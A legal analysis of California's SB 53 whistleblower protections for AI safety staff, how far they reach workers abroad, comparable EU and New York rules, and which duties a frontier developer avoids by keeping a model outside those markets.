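SB 53 bans frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain safety staff who report dangers, and its wording does not require those staff to work in California. But courts have been reluctant to apply California's employment laws to people who live and work elsewhere. An engineer in Singapore who wanted to tell the authorities about a dangerous fault in her company's model would probably have to rely on Singapore's law, while a colleague from San Francisco on a short posting there would probably keep California's protection. No court appears to have interpreted this part of SB 53.

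### Who counts as a covered employee

These protections, in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the California Labor Code, apply to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition covers a researcher who tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon and an engineer who guards the weights against theft, but not a salesperson who comes across an alarming memo.

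SB-53's ban on retaliation covers only employees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that late amendments removed contractors, leaving outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) unprotected. The Future of Privacy Forum wrongly describes the ban as covering "employees or contractors". Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) correctly limits the protection to employees responsible for these risks.

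The definition does not specify whose employee the person must be. An employee of an outside testing company whose job is to assess these risks could therefore argue that the definition covers her, but the committee's explanation makes that argument hard to win. A contractor hired directly by the developer may have a better argument, because California law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the business proves otherwise, whatever the contract calls her.

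The Labor Code provisions also cover more models than the rest of SB 53. Their definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident refer to foundation models, with no minimum computing power. They count theft of a model's weights as an incident even if it causes only property damage, while the reporting rules require death or injury. An engineer who protects a small model can therefore be a covered employee if another model makes her company a frontier developer.

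### What she can report, and to whom

A covered employee can report information if she has reasonable cause to believe it shows that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules. She can report even if her belief turns out to be wrong or the danger is only to people outside California.

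A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list of recipients does not include journalists, foreign regulators or the Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report critical safety incidents to that office. She can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

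A frontier developer must not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents such a report, and must not retaliate against an employee for making one. Large frontier developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused.

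If a researcher reports a danger to the Attorney General in March and is dismissed in May, she must first show in court that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A plan to close her whole team, approved in January, might be enough.

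An employee who sues can also ask for a temporary order, for example to keep her job while the case continues. The court must consider whether refusing would discourage her colleagues from speaking up, and the order stays in force during an appeal. SB 53's civil penalty does not cover retaliation, so enforcement depends largely on lawsuits by employees, including those at smaller frontier developers.

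### Does the text require work in California?

None of these provisions specifies a place of work. The notice rule suggests that the legislature was thinking of more than one office. A developer can comply by displaying a notice in "any workplace maintained by the frontier developer", giving new staff an equivalent notice and periodically sending one to remote workers. Or it can send every covered employee a written notice each year and make sure they acknowledge it. Read literally, the first option would require a San Francisco company to put up the notice in its London office.

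The word "any" is weak evidence that the legislature meant to include offices abroad. California's overtime statute refers to "any work" and "any employee", but in *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011) the Supreme Court of California read those words to cover all employment in the state and did not extend them to employment elsewhere.

The rule on temporary orders determines which Californian court can hear a case, not which employees the law protects. It lets an employee apply for an order in any county where the violation allegedly occurred or where "the person", apparently meaning the developer, resides or does business. An employee abroad could argue that the second option would be unnecessary if every violation happened in California. But that option is also useful when a developer retaliates in one Californian county and has its headquarters in another.

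### The Oracle employee in Montreal

The text does not settle the question, so a court would start from the presumption against extraterritoriality. The closest decision concerns California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report suspected legal violations.

Tayo Daramola lived in Montreal and worked from home for Oracle Canada, a subsidiary of Oracle, which was then based in California. He managed a software project for colleges in Texas, Utah and Washington and came to believe that Oracle was defrauding them. He reported this to Oracle's American company and the US securities regulator. Oracle then removed him from the project, and a manager lowered his performance rating. He resigned and sued in California under section 1102.5 and two federal laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his whole case (*Daramola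 v. Oracle America, Inc*, FindLaw).

On the federal claims, the court considered where his employment relationship was centred. He had American managers, colleagues and customers, and submitted his hours to Oracle's American company. But he lived in Canada, a Canadian company employed him, and Canadian law governed his contract. The court decided that the Canadian facts outweighed the American ones, and that his claims under California law failed for the same reasons. Logging in to servers in California did not count as working there. The court also cited *McPherson v. EF Intercultural Foundation* (2020), in which a California appeals court refused to apply the state's labour laws to a nonresident's work elsewhere, even if the work focused on people in California.

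*Daramola* is a serious obstacle for staff abroad, but it does not settle the question for SB 53. California's courts do not have to follow a federal court's view of state law, and this court discussed state law in only a few sentences. The plaintiff also made no argument about what the federal protections were mainly meant to regulate, which is central to the federal test. The court accepted that an overseas employee's relationship with an American parent company might be so "intertwined" that American law could apply.

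### When managers in California make the decision

Federal courts have not been receptive to an argument that staff abroad will often make, that the retaliation happened at headquarters. In *Garvey*, a 2022 decision that the *Daramola* court followed, an American working for Morgan Stanley in Hong Kong claimed that managers in the United States had orchestrated the retaliation against him. The court held that this did not make the case domestic, because the alleged retaliation concerned his job with a foreign employer.

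California's test may be more favourable to the employee, because it depends on where the unlawful conduct occurred. In *Sullivan*, the court separated the unlawful failure to pay from the decision behind it, but that separation is harder to make for retaliation. A manager who dismisses an employee for reporting a danger forms the unlawful motive and acts on it in the same decision. The company would answer that a dismissal harms nobody until it takes effect, which happens where the employee works. Both arguments are plausible, and the California Supreme Court has not chosen between them for whistleblower laws.

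### Clauses that choose the governing law

An employment contract often specifies which country's law governs it. Daramola's contract chose Canadian law, which counted against him, although the court treated this as one factor among several. A clause choosing foreign law should matter less for someone who works in California. The Supreme Court of California noted that employees cannot sign away their right to overtime, and a developer could hardly avoid SB 53's ban on gagging contracts by adding a clause that chooses English law.

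A clause in the employment contract choosing California law could help an employee abroad. In *Gravquick v. Trimble Navigation* (2003), a federal appeals court applied a California statute on equipment dealers to a Danish dealer because the contract chose California law and the statute had no express geographical limit. SB 53 has none either. But that case involved a commercial contract rather than an employment contract, and a court could also decide that the presumption against extraterritoriality is itself a limit, which the parties cannot remove by agreement.

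### A London researcher dismissed from San Francisco

Suppose a safety researcher lives in London and works for the British subsidiary of a San Francisco developer under a contract governed by English law. She tells California's Attorney General that the company has hidden alarming test results, and managers in San Francisco order her dismissal. Her position is very close to Daramola's, so section 1107.1 probably does not protect her. If the San Francisco company employed her directly, supervised her every day and had chosen California law for her contract, her chances would improve, but the result would be uncertain.

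She may have a better case against a company rule that forbids staff to report. The Act prohibits "making" and "adopting" such a rule as well as enforcing it. If lawyers in San Francisco write a single confidentiality policy for staff worldwide that prohibits reports to the Attorney General, the company has made and adopted the policy in California. The company could reply that the Act protects only staff in California from such policies. But if the policy also covers the San Francisco staff, it is unlawful as applied to them, and the company would probably have to rewrite it.

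British law protects more reliably against dismissal. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that they are disclosing, in the public interest, a danger to health or safety or a breach of a legal obligation. It expressly covers problems that arise outside the United Kingdom or fall under another country's law. The Act readily protects reports to an employer, or to listed British regulators within their fields, but sets stricter conditions for reports to other outsiders, such as California's Attorney General. The researcher should therefore take legal advice before contacting him.

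### A California employee on a posting abroad

Suppose a researcher lives in Oakland, works at the San Francisco headquarters and spends four months at the company's data centre in Norway. While there, she tells her manager in San Francisco that technicians have left model weights unencrypted, in breach of the company's framework, and he fires her.

California's protection very probably still applies to her, because over the year she works mainly in California, she is due to return there, and the manager acted there. These links are close to the ones that mattered in *Ward v. United Airlines*, where the court looked at where employees mainly worked or were based.

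The company might cite *Tidewater*, an older case about boat crews. As the Supreme Court of California later explained, that decision mentioned only the possibility that California's wage rules might apply to residents who leave the state during a working day and return at the end of it. A four-month posting is much longer, but *Tidewater* did not rule out coverage during longer absences. The comparison with wages is also imperfect. A court can divide overtime by the day and apply different laws to work done in different places, but a dismissal ends the whole job, so it makes more sense to ask where that job is based.

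The answer becomes less certain as the posting gets longer, and none of these cases sets a maximum period. If she gives up her home in Oakland, signs a Norwegian contract and has no return date, her case starts to resemble Daramola's.

The company might ask her to sign a posting agreement governed by Norwegian law. Section 925 of the Labor Code generally lets an employee who primarily lives and works in California void a term that would deprive her of the state's protection in a dispute arising in California. This does not apply if her own lawyer helped negotiate the term. The company could still argue that this dispute arose in Norway.

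### A safety employee of a lab with no California office

A safety employee in Seoul would almost certainly not be protected under SB 53 if her Korean employer has no office or staff in California. She works in Korea, and her managers would decide on and carry out any retaliation there. Reporting to California's Attorney General would not change this, just as reporting to the US securities regulator did not help Daramola. She could still send the report, and the Attorney General could use it, but she would have to rely on Korean law if she lost her job.

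The result would be different if she worked for the same lab from home in Los Angeles. She would be working in California, and SB 53's notice rule expressly includes remote workers. If her employer is a frontier developer, it very probably owes her the Act's protections even though she is its only connection with the state. A foreign lab should therefore check its confidentiality agreements before hiring even one safety researcher there.

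### Other routes for whistleblowers

Safety staff can also use more general laws, some of which protect more people or cover more subjects than SB 53.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (Labor Code section 1107.1) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | Attorney General, federal authorities and some people in the company |
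| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees generally | A suspected violation of law | Government agencies, managers and colleagues who can investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of the AI Act | The company, national authorities and the AI Office |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A suspected violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |

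#### California's general law

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, business groups opposed SB 53's whistleblower provisions because they thought section 1102.5 already covered AI safety and set a clearer standard by requiring a suspected illegal act. Supporters could cite a warning from the experts Governor Newsom had convened that a company might release a model without following its own safety policy and break no law.

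SB 53 partly closes that gap. A large frontier developer that breaches its own framework now violates the law, and any employee can report this under section 1102.5, so the salesperson with the alarming memo has some protection. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who are not "covered employees". But section 1102.5 has the same territorial limits, which defeated Daramola's claim.

#### The EU

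Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 where people can report a model provider anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The Directive treats reports to EU bodies like reports to national authorities, so an employee can go straight to the AI Office and still be protected. Unlike SB 53, the Directive also protects employees who go to the press in some cases, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public.

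The Directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the employer retaliated. In California, she must first show that the report contributed to the harm.

The Directive takes effect through the member states' own laws and does not specify where a whistleblower must work. For an employee in Dublin, Irish law is usually the starting point. Under the EU's rules on employment contracts, a clause choosing California law cannot deprive her of the mandatory protections of the country where she habitually works, and she is still treated as habitually working there during a temporary posting elsewhere. The London researcher cannot rely on the Directive in the same way, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

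The Directive protects reports about breaches of EU law. An employee in Dublin who reports that an internal model in Texas is dangerous may therefore not be reporting a breach if the AI Act does not cover that model. But she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and within the Directive's scope. If colleagues in Dublin also use the model, the legal uncertainty about internal use helps her, because a reasonable person could believe that the Act applies.

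An employee in Seoul can also use the AI Office's channel, for example to report a Korean model on sale in the EU. The Directive is unlikely to stop a Korean employer from dismissing her in Korea, so anonymity will probably protect her better than any right to sue.

#### New York

According to Cooley, the amended RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection of its own. Descriptions of the earlier bill can mislead because it went through several versions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described protections for employees and contractors, with a $10,000 penalty for each violation, but it cited an early text. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the two states' laws soon afterwards and listed whistleblower protection in California's law but not in New York's bill.

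Staff in New York can instead use section 740 of the state's Labor Law. It covers more people than SB 53 because it includes individual contractors and people who do not work on safety. Before going to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, but there are exceptions, including for an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.

Section 740 does not specify a place of work either, but New York's highest court has limited the reach of comparable laws. In *Hoffman v. Parade Publications* (2010), a man who lived in Georgia and worked in Atlanta claimed that managers in New York had dismissed him because of his age. The court held that a nonresident could use the state's anti-discrimination laws only if the discrimination had an impact in New York, and that making the decision there was not enough. If courts interpret section 740 the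 same way, a London researcher dismissed by managers in Manhattan would have no claim under it.

The RAISE Act will still affect what staff in New York can report. From January 2027, a developer that breaks its framework for a model sold in New York violates state law, and section 740 protects an employee in Manhattan who reports this. If the breach concerns only a model with no link to New York, the employee would be protected only if they reasonably believed that the developer had violated another law or that the model posed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

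## Which duties can a developer avoid by keeping a model abroad?

A developer that trains, uses and sells a model only outside the EU, California and New York avoids the EU's and New York's duties for that model, and probably California's too. If the developer does other business in those places, the answer changes most in California, where a court may have to decide whether a company that sells one model in the state also has duties for another it keeps abroad.

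### Each duty and its trigger

In the table, a model counts as kept abroad if nobody in the territory trains it, runs it, uses it or buys access to it. The last column covers developers that also sell an older, separately trained frontier model in the territory.

| Trigger | Duty | Developer with no other link to the territory | Developer that sells an older model there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | California: publish and follow a framework | Probably avoided | Disputed |
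| Training | California: make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Probably avoided | Probably owed for statements aimed at California |
| Training | California: report critical safety incidents | Probably avoided | Disputed |
| Training | California: protect safety staff who report dangers | Avoided | Owed only to staff who work in California |
| Internal use | California: send summaries of internal risk | Probably avoided | Disputed |
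| Release anywhere | California: publish a transparency report | Probably avoided | Probably avoided |
| Model's link with New York | New York: framework, internal-risk summaries, transparency report, incident reports, no false statements | Avoided | Probably avoided |
| Developer's own activity in New York | New York: file a disclosure statement and pay a share of costs | Avoided | Owed because of the older model |
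| Plan to enter the EU market | EU: notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model | Very probably avoided if there is no such plan | The same, but the Commission may doubt that there is no plan |
| Entry to the EU market | EU: documentation, information for downstream companies, copyright policy, training summary, representative | Avoided | Avoided |
| Entry to the EU market | EU: evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Avoided | Avoided |

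The table has no separate EU row for internal use because the developer in it has nobody in the EU using the model. If staff in a Dublin office start to use it, the answers in both rows on market entry become disputed. The EU answers in the last column also depend on separate training, because the Commission treats everything built on one large pre-training run as a single model.

Most of the answers for California are only probable because they depend on the presumption against extraterritoriality.

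### One lab in four situations

Suppose that in March 2027, when all three laws are in force, a lab in Seoul has only one frontier model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and earned $2 billion worldwide the previous year. The lab meets California's and New York's definitions of a large frontier developer, and its model's training computation is 30 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Unless stated otherwise, the lab has no staff, servers or customers in the EU, California or New York.

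#### The lab uses the model only at home

The lab has no duties under the EU Act or the RAISE Act, and probably none under SB 53. It does not have to tell any of the three governments that the model exists, although Korean law may impose its own duties.

Under each law, a different fact would change whether a developer can avoid duties by keeping a model abroad. In the EU, the dispute over internal use would arise if an engineer in Dublin had access to the model. The answer would change in New York if a researcher in Manhattan had helped to train the model, and in California if managers in San Francisco had directed the training.

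#### The lab uses the model to run a service sold in the EU

The lab now sells translations to companies in Lyon. The companies send documents to Seoul, where the model translates them, and receive the finished text without using the model directly.

The Commission would treat the lab as a provider because the model is essential to a service for third parties in the EU. The lab could argue that it has supplied translations and not a model, and no court has settled the point. If that argument fails, the lab has all the duties in the EU rows of the table. It should plan to meet them, because it would have needed to appoint a representative before the service began.

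The result would change if the lab used a different model for its European customers. The large model would then stay outside the Act, although the lab might have duties for the other one. If the lab instead let the companies in Lyon send requests directly to the large model, it would lose its best argument, because it would be supplying the model itself.

A lab that enters the EU market may also have to disclose what it does with the model at home. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice must describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. They must also outline the techniques they plan to use to develop it further over the next six months.

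The sales to Lyon do not affect the lab's duties in California or New York. A single customer in Albany would bring the model under the RAISE Act, and a customer in Sacramento would oblige the lab to produce a transparency report under SB 53.

#### The lab sells access to a company whose product reaches France

Here the lab sells access in Seoul to a Korean software company, which builds the model into a design tool and sells the tool in France.

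On the Commission's reading, the lab becomes the model's provider when the tool goes on sale, unless by then its contract clearly excludes the EU for both the model and the customer's products. In that case, the software company becomes the provider and the lab has no EU duties.

A sale in Seoul followed by one in France does not connect the model to California or New York. But if the software company also sold the tool in New York, the RAISE Act would cover the model, and the lab could not pass its duties to the software company, as it can in the EU. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a company that only builds applications on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer. Only the lab would therefore have a frontier developer's duties.

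If the tool were sold in California, the state's Attorney General could cite that sale as a connection to the state. The lab could still answer that it had deployed its model only in Seoul.

#### The lab has five researchers in New York and a safety employee in San Francisco

The five researchers run the model every day from an office in Manhattan. If its weights are on servers in New York, the model is operating there and the RAISE Act applies. If the servers are in Seoul, the Act probably still applies, particularly if the researchers are using the model to develop its successor.

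The lab then has all the New York duties in the table except the transparency report, which is not due until it deploys the model. It should have filed its disclosure statement before the researchers began. It could avoid all these duties by blocking access to the model from the New York office, provided the researchers did not help develop it in some other way.

In California, the lab very probably owes its safety employee whistleblower protections because she works there. It is less clear that one employee is enough to trigger SB 53's other duties. The lab has the better argument if she only reviews test results that colleagues send her from Seoul. The Attorney General has a much stronger case if she decides from San Francisco how the lab trains or secures the model.

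The dispute over California's framework would matter little, because the lab has to publish nearly the same document for New York. It would matter more for the internal-risk summaries and incident reports, which the lab would have to send to a second authority.

As in the first situation, the EU Act does not apply unless the lab gives somebody in an EU office access to the model.

### Enforcement against an absent developer

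In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These powers are a serious threat to a company with many European customers, but they would have no effect on a lab that uses its model only in its own country, because it has no European sales to stop.

etailment also mentions the €890 million in fines that the Commission imposed on Google in July under the Digital Markets Act. Google has a large European business to protect and money in the EU from which to pay. The Seoul lab may have neither.

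Under the AI Act, the Commission could fine the lab at most 3% of its turnover, or $60 million. The Commission can fine only a provider, so a lab that has stayed out of the EU has a defence against any fine. The lab could be wrong that it has stayed out, for example because a customer took the model to France under a contract that did not exclude the EU. The Commission could then try to collect the fine from any assets the lab had in the EU. If the lab had none there, the Commission might need help from a Korean court, and courts in many countries refuse to enforce another government's penalties.

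The Commission has more influence when another company sells the model in Europe. If it restricted the model inside the design tool, the software company would have to withdraw the tool or change supplier. The lab's customer would then pressure it to comply.

The states would also struggle to collect penalties. California's Attorney General would have to persuade a court that it had jurisdiction over the lab, win the case and then find assets to seize. The state would collect at most $1 million, which is 0.05% of the lab's revenue. It could try to seize money that American customers owed the lab, but a lab with American customers is no longer absent from the American market.

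New York would find its law easier to enforce in the fourth situation, because the lab has an office, equipment and probably a bank account in Manhattan. The office that administers the RAISE Act can itself impose the daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement, after notice and a hearing. Only the Attorney General can seek larger penalties, because the New York State Senate text gives private citizens no right to sue. In California, by contrast, the safety employee could sue the lab herself if it punished her for reporting a danger.

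A foreign lab might still comply with duties that nobody could easily enforce against it. It may want to enter the market later, and an unpaid penalty would make that harder. Large customers may also ask whether it has broken the law elsewhere.

### Access to models that are not on sale

The Commission has mostly relied on negotiation when a model is not on the EU market. In *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in July that the EU's new plan for AI and cybersecurity consisted mostly of recommendations, while Brussels relied on negotiated access to American models. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that members of the European Parliament were dissatisfied with the EU's position and concerned about models such as Claude Mythos, even after the director of the AI Office had described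 the powers the office would have from August.

The Commission's public advice may encourage developers to keep models off the EU market. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This is sensible advice for protecting customers, but a company that follows it also avoids the duties to assess the model's risks and report serious incidents, unless its internal use of the model counts as placing it on the EU market.

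### The Commission's information requests in 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, less than a month after they took effect. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, so the first recipients included developers outside the EU.

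Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two sets. In the first, on safety, the Commission asked how companies protect their models, whether independent experts evaluate them, and how companies monitor them once they are on the market. In the second, it asked more than 30 companies for detailed summaries of their training content and an explanation of how they comply with EU copyright law. These companies had neither published such summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

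The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Rhein-Zeitung reported that in October Virkkunen told journalists they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models in the EU. The newspaper did not name the Chinese companies, which could be providers simply because they have published a model's weights without restriction.

None of these accounts identifies a recipient that had nothing on the EU market. The requests therefore show that the Commission will pursue foreign developers, but not that it claims authority over those absent from that market. According to etailment, the Commission declined to comment when asked about the models involved in the summer's security incidents and whether they were available in the EU.

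The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but did not specify which. She added that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

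These questions give some indication of how the Commission interprets the duty to report serious incidents. It asked for the total and then for the European cases, so it seems to assume that it may ask about incidents elsewhere. That does not prove that a provider must report every foreign incident without being asked, and both companies were already providers of other models.

An absent lab that received such a request would have good grounds to reply that the power does not cover it. The European Commission's *Article 91* page describes a power to request information from providers of general-purpose models, and the absent lab is not one. Mondaq notes that a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The lab should therefore check where its staff and customers use the model before it replies. If it denied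 being a provider and the Commission then found engineers using the model in Dublin, it could also face a fine for giving incorrect information.

### Does staying out of a market save money?

The lab should compare the cost of complying with the profit it would lose by turning customers away. It needs at least this much in annual sales to make entry worthwhile:

sales needed = annual cost of complying ÷ profit on each extra dollar of sales

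If the lab needed 20 more people to meet its EU duties, at $400,000 each, complying would cost $8 million a year. If it kept 40 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, because it has already paid to train the model, it would need $20 million in EU sales to cover that cost, or 1% of its worldwide revenue. If complying cost $40 million a year, it would need $100 million, or 5%. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a lab of this size would need unusually high compliance costs, or very few potential EU customers, to save money by staying out of the EU.

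The American duties should cost less than the EU's because they mainly require documents. Morrison Foerster also expects the amended RAISE Act to make it easier to comply in several states. Under the California Legislature's text, a developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger its cybersecurity from the documents it publishes, if it explains the removals and keeps the full version for five years. The main unknown in New York is how much of the regulator's costs a developer will have to pay.

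A developer that already sells another systemic-risk model in the EU avoids less work by withholding its newest one. The European Commission accepts a single copyright policy for all of a provider's models, and expects that providers can develop some safety measures once and reuse them. To sell the new model there, the developer would still have to document and evaluate it separately, but it would already have the staff, the representative and the procedures.

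A developer that excludes the EU can also lose sales outside Europe. A Korean software company that hopes to sell its product in France has a reason to choose another lab's model. Tencent had a similar problem before it dropped its exclusion for Hy3.

Copyright could reverse the calculation if the lab had to retrain the model because it had ignored copyright owners' opt-outs. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Repeating a run of 3 × 10^26 operations would take about 208 million chip-hours and cost about $417 million. If the lab makes 40 cents of profit per dollar of sales, it would need more than $1 billion in EU sales, over half its present revenue, to recover that sum.

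Faced with that bill, the lab might well find it cheaper to stay out of the EU.
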